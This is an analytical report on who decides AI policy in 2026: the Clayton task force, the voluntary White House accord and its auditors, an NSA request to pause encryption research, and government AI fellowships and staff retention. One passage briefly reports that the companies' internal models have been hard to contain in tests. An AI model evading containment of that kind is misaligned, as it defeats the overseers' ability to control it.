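| Job | What the holder can decide | How fast | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief executive | Whether to train, release or hold back a model | Hours | The board, or nobody if a founder controls the votes |
| Company director | Who the chief executive is | Days | Shareholders or trustees |
| Company safety staff | What to test, and what to tell managers | Days | Their managers |
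| President or prime minister | Orders to agencies, export rules, pressure on companies | Days to weeks | Voters or their party |
| Leader's close adviser | What the leader reads and hears | Hours | The leader |
| Intelligence or defence official | Secret requests to companies, what the military buys | Days to months | The leader, for those at the top |
| Government tester | What to test and how to describe the results | Weeks | A minister |
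| Legislator's staff | Wording of bills, questions at hearings | Weeks to years | The legislator, or voters |
| Outside auditor | Whether a company's safety controls work | Months | Usually the company that pays |
| EU official | Fines, and orders to withdraw a model from sale | Months to years | The Commission, with difficulty |
| Chinese official | Whether a public chatbot may launch | Weeks to months | The Communist Party |

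The speeds are rough judgements, but in an intelligence explosion, people who can act in hours would make most of the choices. People who need years would influence events mainly through rules they had set up beforehand.

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Segerie, the French think-tank head who wants more advocates, notes that the Act does not cover models a company uses only internally, which may include its most powerful ones. Industry also has much better access to officials than anyone else. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

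Chinese companies have to register a public chatbot with the internet regulator before they launch it, which gives the regulator's officials an unusually direct veto. A foreign funder can't place anyone in those jobs, so the nearest substitute is someone who knows the officials. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and whoever staffs the American side will have a very important job during a real incident.

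Congressional staff are about to gain influence. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were bracing for this outcome before the vote. Committee staff can prepare a hearing in weeks, but a law could take years and would need President Trump's signature.

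### A securities lawyer gets the AI portfolio

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a task force that coordinates the government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

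Clayton had made his career in corporate law. Washington Examiner's *What to know about Jay Clayton, Trump's new pick for intelligence chief* describes his work at a New York law firm, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, and as a federal prosecutor. CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump Taps Ex-SEC Chairman Jay Clayton as Intelligence Chief* noted that he had never served in an intelligence agency. The choice was Trump's, and he picked a capable lawyer he already knew.

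Clayton's expertise may suit the job better than it first appears. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that he has earned mostly positive reviews in Washington, and that the task force is concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The companies have promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which is roughly how American law has made public companies check their accounts since 2002. Clayton already knows that law, which the SEC enforces, while an AI safety researcher in his place would have had to learn it from scratch. But he needs somebody to tell him what an auditor should look for inside an AI model, and a trained specialist could be very useful to him there.

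Tulsi Gabbard resigned as intelligence director, Bill Pulte filled in for a few weeks, and the Senate confirmed Clayton in July. An adviser who had spent 2025 earning Gabbard's confidence would have had to start again twice. Working at the agency with the relevant knowledge did not guarantee influence either. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the government's own cybersecurity agency, had no visible role in the project.

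### An accord that began at dinner

The promises that Clayton now oversees started with a conversation between Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president in late September 2026. Gold (2026) broke the story in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, and Stan (2026) describes what followed in *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before a White House lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

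On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's name for AI). The accord took about a week, fits on one page and sets no penalties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what it lists, or had promised to. Zuckerberg's judgement counted most, but he was choosing from ideas that other people had already made familiar.

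On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates:

- By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Much of the judgement now passes to people few politicians have heard of. The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and someone has to decide what that means.

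An auditor's power depends on whether the client can dismiss it for reporting bad news. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board. The accord has a board committee too, but its members will be reviewing their own company's voluntary promises. Still, six of the most important AI companies needed an auditor at three months' notice. Only people who already knew how to test AI systems could take those jobs, so a student who starts a course now will be too late for the first round.

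### The secret request about codes

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the American government. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. This stayed secret until reporters learned of it in December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

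It is unclear whether all the companies paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. The NSA's influence may go further than this one request. When reposting VandeHei's article on the forum LessWrong, interstice (2026) drew attention to a passage reporting that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) reports that the agency is also considering tighter restrictions.

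Company researchers first had to recognise what their results meant, and executives had to decide to tell the government. NSA officials then judged how dangerous the results were, fearing among other things that China might steal the work, and the executives decided how far to comply. Of the events of 2026, this one most supports training specialists early, because the NSA has employed mathematicians for decades and its staff could understand what the company reported.

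It gives much less support to training them in think tanks. Encryption policy experts at research institutes took no part in these conversations, however good their papers were, because they didn't know the conversations were happening. A funder can't grant security clearances, but it can encourage people to apply for jobs that come with a clearance several years before they need it.

### Staff who doubt their own models

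On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies' internal models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

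The companies' answers make clear that their executives will decide whether to slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back. OpenAI's executives made such a decision on 28 September, when the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. No official had to approve the halt, and none could easily have forced it.

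Safety staff still have some power because they know about problems first and can talk to reporters or leave. OpenAI's employees showed how much a company can depend on its staff when they got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023, though they were defending the chief executive. Safety staff will probably lose power as AI systems do more of the research. If a company can replace most of a team with copies of its own model, the team's threat to resign will have much less effect, and this would happen just when a funder hopes safety staff will have influence.

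### A small circle or a thousand people?

Press accounts of these four events name fewer than twenty people, and only one of them, Amodei, had worked as an AI safety researcher. That fits the view that a small circle decides, as does the history of Trump's order on testing AI models. A draft in May would have given the government 90 days with an advanced model before its release. Trump postponed the signing ceremony, then signed a new version less than two weeks later (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Under the signed order, the government asks for only a month (Defense One, 2026, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*).

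PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the delay followed objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, who had already left his job as a White House adviser on AI. His objections were part of the reason the government's testers lost two-thirds of their time with each model, though he held no government post.

Segerie thinks that what the top few people can do depends on what 100 to 1,000 others believe, including officials, legislators, journalists and people inside the companies. The June order also gives this view some support, since Trump had abolished a similar review 17 months earlier and made nearly the opposite decision once the mood had changed. Briefings may have had little to do with that change. Segerie himself allows that one alarming new model may have done more to alert politicians to AI-assisted hacking than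 all the advocacy groups combined.

There is a little direct evidence of how the wider layer affects those at the top. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj et al., 2025), twelve decision-makers in North America and Europe answered questionnaires about their own power. One, a senator, said it would be impossible to consider all the important nuances of so many issues without interest groups. He asks each group who disagrees with it, and discounts its views at once if he later finds that it left out a major objection. Most of the twelve were fairly easy to reach, but few had regular contact with groups outside their own institution. A sample of twelve volunteers proves very little, but the senator's method is useful to know for people who plan to lobby him.

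Segerie's habits fit the small-circle view better than his argument does. In France he would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter for AI than try to persuade the whole parliament. Both views can be right if a different small circle makes each decision. Johnson was in the circle that produced the accord, the NSA's officials were in another, and Sacks was in a third. Hardly anyone in 2025 could have predicted all of those circles, but most of their members were already in Segerie's layer of a thousand.

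This is bad for a funder who hopes to pick the future decision-maker, but somewhat better for one who trains the staff of people already in the layer. For Ruth's question about the Moon, the first circle might not include the State Department, since SpaceX could land equipment at the lunar south pole while her office was still drafting.

### 2030 or 2040?

Whether it is worth training students for these jobs depends on how soon rapid AI progress comes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after the article, in a debate Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. These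 forecasts are of different things, since AI could match top experts years before it did all the work. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that beats every human expert before 2029, so even a funder who fully trusts his forecasts should prepare for that possibility.

Nearly all the people who will hold senior jobs in 2030 are in mid-career today. A student who is 20 now will be 24 in 2030 and 34 in 2040, and Ruth will be 32 in 2030 and 42 in 2040. Halperin got to the Pentagon in his twenties, but the early climate scientists were at least 47 when they gained influence.

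American elections make the early deadline tighter. The winner of the November 2028 election will be president in 2030, and the new administration will fill about 4,000 political jobs, many of them with people the campaign already knows. A funder who believes Patel therefore has about two years to get somebody noticed by a campaign. By 2040, three presidential elections will have passed, and today's contacts will be much less useful.

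Which roles hold power depends on the path to AGI as well as the date it arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several paths. On one, AI has modest effects until a sudden breakthrough, so AGI arrives in a world whose main institutions have barely changed, and today's list of important jobs stays roughly right. On another, AI first speeds up the whole economy, creates trillionaires and puts many people out of work, so quite different groups may be in power when AGI arrives. Forethought thinks planners give the sudden path too much attention because it is easier to picture. If so, a list of important jobs from 2026 could be badly out of date even by 2032.

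### How to spread the bets

Whether it is better to place experienced people or train students depends on when the crucial decisions come. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $30 million can either move 100 experienced people into better-placed jobs or train 300 students. If the decisions come in 2030, each experienced person has a 10% chance of being in the right post and each student has a 0.5% chance. If they come in 2040, the chances are 5% and 6%.

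| Chance that the date is 2030 | Experienced people in the right post | Students in the right post |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 15 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 9 | 5 |

On these numbers, funding students is better unless the chance of the early date is above about 60%. But Forethought points out that people who come to the problem later can work on later changes, but only people already aware of it can work on the early ones, which weakens the case for students. If the date turns out to be 2040, another funder can still train a 28-year-old in 2031, who will be 37 by 2040. Some of today's students would therefore be doing work that others would have done anyway. Halving their chance of mattering in 2040 to reflect this lowers the break-even point to about a third. A funder undecided between Patel and Erdil should then favour experienced people but still fund some students.

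The funder should also spread people across jobs that different people control, since one election could remove everyone placed in the White House. With money for ten experienced people, a funder might help three into career government jobs that need a security clearance, three into firms that audit AI companies, two into company safety teams, one into a congressional office and one into the European Commission. An election would directly threaten only the one in Congress, and chief executives who disliked criticism could remove at most the five at audit firms and on company safety teams.

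Grants to students can be less specific. Nobody knows which offices will matter in fourteen years, so funding the study of mathematics, law or Chinese would be safer than funding a specialism in today's accord. Patel's forecast moved by several years in less than a year, so a funder who sets the split between students and experienced people in 2026 should review it in 2027.

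## How have people been trained and placed in government AI roles since 2023?

Several organisations already find people who understand AI and place them in government offices, as that funder would have to do. Some are charities that lend experts to offices and pay their salaries. Governments have also hired AI specialists directly, with much larger targets.

The charity closest to Dafoe's field-building model is the Horizon Institute for Public Service in Washington. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, saw the need for it while recruiting for CSET, the think tank Jason Matheny founded in 2019. Many technical applicants knew a great deal about AI but had never worked in policy. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He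 thought this kept useful people out of government. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded a trial group of fellows in 2022, and Horizon then became a separate organisation.

### From application to office

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows, which describes each step.

Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. Horizon then interviews the stronger applicants, checks their references and pays them to do a short work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. It wants people who already know a technology well, whether from a job, a degree or private study, and doesn't require policy experience.

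From January to March, the new fellows take an online course that they can fit around a job. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. In April and May, each fellow decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a place.

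Horizon fellows usually start work in the summer. The office directs their work and Horizon pays their salary, so a senator gets an AI specialist for free. Fellows can stay for up to two years, and Horizon helps them look for a permanent job afterward.

| Level | Typical experience | Length of term | Salary for 2027 | Where they can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no doctorate | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
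| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | 12 months | $130,000 | Think tanks, Congress, federal agencies |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more | The same, in more responsible roles |

The course covers government because the fellows arrive with technical knowledge. Horizon therefore does a lot to position people but little to train them, relying mostly on universities and companies for training. This is an alternative to the research fellowship Dafoe had in mind. It makes sense if many people outside government already know enough about AI but lack a way in. The approach is less suited to the political rights of digital minds, which hardly anyone inside or outside government knows enough about.

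Horizon would suit Ruth, who is already a lawyer and could learn about space on the job. It has placed people at the State Department, and she could have started there in the summer of 2027, two years earlier than in her imagined career. She would have had few peers in the program, though, since only one of its fellows up to late 2023 worked on space.

The process takes about a year from application to starting work, which is slow for anyone who expects AI to match the best experts by 2030. In July 2026 Horizon therefore opened a faster programme for people who could be useful from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes it as a way to get experienced people, preferably those who have held a security clearance, into executive-branch posts on AI security as soon as possible. Ordinary fellows earn $170,000 to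 $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000.

In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The higher pay conflicts with that aim. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, so a senior rapid response fellow who stayed on as a regular employee would probably take a large pay cut. To get these people in quickly, Horizon seems to have accepted that some of them will leave.

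By January 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was training 35 more, its largest group so far, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). According to its call for 2027 fellows, over 90% of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, a self-reported figure that includes policy jobs outside government. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge reported 100% for the earliest alumni in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but thought it was too soon to judge how much the fellowship had changed their careers.

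Horizon is also fairly expensive. An ordinary fellow will cost about $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, so 35 would cost $5.25 million, about as much as Horizon's total spending in 2024, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Money does not seem to be the main limit, since Horizon had $20 million in assets that year and says in its job advert that staff time is the biggest obstacle to growth.

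### TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships

Two older programmes work in much the same way. TechCongress, which launched in late 2015, places engineers, data scientists and other technologists only in Congress. Its fellows arrive in Washington in January for three weeks of classes on how bills become law, writing memos and planning hearings, then interview with offices in February and March (TechCongress, 2026). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its fellowships since 1973. It takes scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers, and sends most of them to federal agencies for a year.

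| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest class | 35 in 2026 | 15 in 2026 | 148 in 2025–26 |
| Placed before or including that class | More than 80 before it | Nearly 140 including it | More than 4,000 alumni |
| Where they work | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress | 102 in agencies, 38 in Congress, 8 elsewhere |
| After the fellowship | Over 90% in policy or government | Over two-thirds in the public sector | Many in policy, others in universities or industry |

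Most of these people don't work mainly on AI. Only six of the 38 AAAS fellows in Congress belonged to AAAS's special AI group (AAAS, *2025 STPF fellowship template media release*, 2026). TechCongress has widened its search to people who know about energy, space or the delivery of public benefits, because offices asked for help with those subjects too (Khan, *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, 2026).

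AAAS set up its group unusually quickly. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, interviewed on 15 August 2023, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. Wagstaff then advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI for a year. AAAS probably moved this fast because it chose people who needed no technical training and because congressional offices had been taking its fellows for fifty years. A new charity could also choose such people, but it would not have AAAS's reputation.

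The most specific evidence about what fellows do afterward comes from TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), which reports that 35 of 130 former fellows became full-time congressional staff. That 27% rate is impressive for a one-year programme, though TechCongress chooses people who want this kind of job. One of the newest of these staffers, Connor Sandagata, advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data-centre permits.

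Congressional committees will be hiring when control changes in January 2027. The next TechCongress class should arrive that month if the programme keeps to its usual calendar, but Horizon's next fellows won't start until the spring or summer.

### Biden's AI Talent Surge

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also told federal agencies to recruit AI specialists, an effort the White House called the National AI Talent Surge. The White House listed the openings on a single website, and the government's personnel office let agencies use faster ways of hiring. One, called direct hire authority, lets an agency skip the usual scoring and ranking of candidates. Another lets it appoint temporary staff for up to four years.

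Agencies did some of the hiring themselves, and three existing programmes did the rest:

- The Presidential Innovation Fellows are senior technologists who advise an agency for a year.
- The US Digital Corps gives people early in their careers a two-year fellowship that ends in a permanent federal job.
- The US Digital Service was a White House team of experienced engineers who helped agencies improve their services.

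Applications for AI jobs at these programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to the president. The Digital Service received 3,109 new applications, 507 of them from people with AI or related skills. It expected to hire only about eight such people by the summer, so a lack of willing applicants was clearly not what limited its hiring.

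Agencies and programmes had made just over 172 hires by the end of March 2024 and planned another 72 by the end of August. In July 2024, the White House put the total at more than 200. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 people by September 2025 and said they needed over 350 beyond that.

The count of 200 hires covers "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, which include lawyers, product managers and recruiters as well as people who build or test models. Many of the jobs involved using AI to run the government better, for example by speeding up permits or airport security. A few of the new staff worked on making powerful models safe. The total is therefore misleadingly large for somebody worried about post-AGI problems, although an engineer in any agency may be useful when that agency has to make an urgent decision about AI.

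President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, eight months before the September deadline. Many of the new hires were still on probation when his administration began dismissing federal workers.

### Trump's Tech Force

In December 2025 the same personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 engineers and other technologists, mostly early in their careers. They sign up for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year and work on AI and other technology projects across the government. Partner companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, agreed to consider hiring participants afterward.

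The Tech Force and the Digital Corps are nearly the same length, but the Digital Corps led to a permanent government job, while the Tech Force helps people move into industry after two years. The Tech Force's approach may attract better engineers, since a young programmer gives up less by serving. But a participant who hopes to work for Nvidia or OpenAI has a reason not to annoy those companies, and an agency loses its specialists just as they have learned how it works.

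Even 1,000 technologists would be many times the number of people the charities place in a year. But they would mostly build software, while a Horizon fellow on a Senate committee may help write the questions for a hearing. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of which programme puts more people close to decisions about advanced AI.

### London and Brussels

Britain built its expertise by hiring researchers as government staff. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, in June 2023, his department employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced models. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by the spring of 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Its hires included Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind and became chief scientist.

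The British government made this easier by exempting the institute from its usual limits on civil service salaries, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* notes. The institute's adverts for technical jobs have offered up to about £145,000, which is still far below what an AI company pays, so it depends on people who care about the work. It could also recruit from a group of researchers who already knew each other, some of them through GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Early field-building probably did help a government to move fast in this case, since Hogarth already knew whom to contact.

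The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 and said it would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. It offers many of them fixed-term contracts on the Commission's ordinary pay scales. With rare exceptions it hires only EU citizens, so it cannot recruit many of the researchers Britain can. But the AI Office enforces a law, while Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models largely by agreement with the companies. A specialist in Brussels may be paid less and have fewer expert colleagues than one in London, but work more directly on decisions that companies must obey.

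### Did donors buy influence over AI policy?

People reasonably ask what donors want when a charity pays a government adviser's salary. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has close ties to effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found. The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

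Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing. She also thought licensing would protect the biggest companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

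In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar complaint about limits on selling AI chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow had worked on these export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, whose office had hosted a fellow, had just introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones.

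Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk, and lets host offices direct fellows' work. Zwetsloot said Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policies. The *Examiner* itself counted fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and a source close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism and of the case for export controls.

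Funding is the best-documented part of this work. Tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors the filings don't name, so the public can't tell who gave nearly half of the total. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of Congress's ethics office, told Politico that there should be full disclosure, and the critics are right on this point.

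TechCongress' *About Us* says that it takes no corporate money and lets no funder provide more than a quarter of its budget, a limit that Good Ventures' share of Horizon's grants would exceed. The programmes are not entirely separate, however, since Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

The evidence about how Horizon chose fellows is mixed. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship was open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of new technology. The same document said the fellowship valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, and the sentence about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's website. The donor's concerns seem to have influenced whom the programme wanted at the start, even if fellows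 didn't have to hold particular beliefs.

Nobody has shown that a donor told a fellow what to do, or that a fellow changed a bill to suit a donor. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on licensing. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and the Banks office did not answer the *Examiner*'s question. If donors hoped to buy these policies, they had little success in Congress, which never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan and left Banks's proposal out of the defence bill that became law in December 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing, which doesn't fit the theory that the fellows were there to help Anthropic.

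Lazzaro (2023), summarising the Politico story in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is an overstatement, because Politico had found many of the fellows' jobs listed on Horizon's own website.

The clearest attempts to influence policy came from RAND, a think tank. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. That month, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott told other policy groups that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. RAND said that the proposal was an unfinished draft, not one of its reports, and that funders do not affect its conclusions. That October, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. He may have exaggerated his own organisation's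 success. Any influence came through written work by well-connected people, so it is hard to credit to either the papers or the people alone.

Donors who believe in the field-building model can't easily use Horizon's defence, because they fund fellows expecting trained people to change decisions. Fellows who only carry out their offices' wishes may improve a bill's details but will rarely change its direction, and if they do change it, the public has a right to ask who chose and paid them. Donors also have influence without giving instructions, since paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology rather than housing or pensions affects which subjects a senator's office can handle well.

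Technology companies are open to the same criticism. AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported its first AI group in Congress, which included Wagstaff. These companies had an even more direct interest in the laws their money might affect. Congressional offices accept such help because their other source of free advice is often the companies' lobbyists. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million.

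Permanent staff paid by Congress would remove most of the problem with privately funded fellowships. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who broadly supports the fellowships, asked Transformer why Congress relies on private money when it "can just hire it itself". Congress used to employ its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports for committees over 23 years and cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995. One advocate of reviving it thinks a new version would cost closer to $100 million. Kosar says few politicians will argue for more staff, because voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many.

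## Do the people placed in government stay there?

Kosar's suggestion that Congress hire its own experts depends on those experts staying. The executive branch began hiring its own AI specialists in late 2023, and most of them were gone within about eighteen months.

### The Talent Surge after January 2025

The Biden administration's Talent Surge had brought in about 250 AI specialists by October 2024, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). By the following April, the Trump administration had pushed out most of them, former officials told TIME (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit the group, guessed that 10%, or about 25 people, were still in the federal government. Nobody seems to have published a proper count.

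Quirarte also resigned after 23 days, saying that staff were "operating out of fear". She had worked in California's state government under different administrations and had meant to stay through this change of president.

New federal employees normally serve one or two years of probation, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily than long-serving staff. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the federal job adverts asking for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025. The routes agencies used to hire quickly in 2024 had also made the new staff easy to dismiss. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, fired hundreds of recent technology hires,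 including people on fixed terms. It also took over the US Digital Service, and Musk closed 18F, an office that built online services for other agencies.

The same thing could happen to people placed now. Suppose Ruth starts at the State Department as a Horizon fellow in the summer of 2027 and gets a permanent job there a year later. She would still be on probation when a new president takes office in January 2029.

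Few of the Talent Surge hires had worked on dangerous AI, but losing the rest was still wasteful because the Trump administration wanted to hire people like them. In April 2025 its budget director told agencies to recruit people who had designed and run AI systems, and in December the administration launched the Tech Force. Deirdre Mulligan, who had directed the Biden White House's AI office, expects many candidates to hesitate to take government jobs after seeing what happened.

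### How unusual was this?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected staffing figures from 22 large agencies. As GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) sets out, about 378,000 people left these agencies during 2025 and 127,000 joined. Some of the agencies matter more than others for AI:

| Agency | Change in staff over 2025 | Departures as share of workforce | Hires as share of workforce |
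|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (includes the AI testing centre) | −14.7% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| State | −13.4% | 22.8% | 8.9% |
| Defense | −10.7% | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| Energy | −29.4% | 33.5% | 3.4% |
| General Services Administration (included 18F) | −36.8% | 47.4% | 2.1% |
| Homeland Security | −0.9% | 12.1% | 11.2% |
| All 22 agencies | −11.3% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

These figures do not separate out technologists. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) puts the number who left government in the thousands.

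Most people who left chose to, at least formally. About 83% retired or resigned, and a third of all those who left did so after accepting an offer of paid leave in exchange for resigning. Agencies reported only 6,697 dismissals during probation, under 2% of departures. That is fewer than news coverage in early 2025 suggested, perhaps partly because two courts ordered agencies to reinstate dismissed people before higher courts suspended the orders. Dismissed fixed-term staff would be counted in a separate category of nearly 40,000 people. If Quirarte is right, nine in ten Talent Surge hires left, voluntarily or not, compared with fewer than two in ten of the whole federal workforce.

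Even the general departure rate is a problem for a funder who wants people in government years from now. If 17.6% of staff left every year, only 38 of every 100 people placed in 2026 would still be there in 2031. At 6% a year, which is closer to normal, 73 would. The estimate of 38 is probably too low, since 2025 was exceptional and the 17.6% rate includes temporary staff. But new recruits tend to leave sooner than longer-serving staff, so a funder who wants one person like Ruth in the State Department in 2031 should probably plan to place two or three.

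### One office, three names

The US AI testing centre survived the cuts, but its name, mission and directors changed. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary staff at the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Axios reported that this could "gut" the institute.

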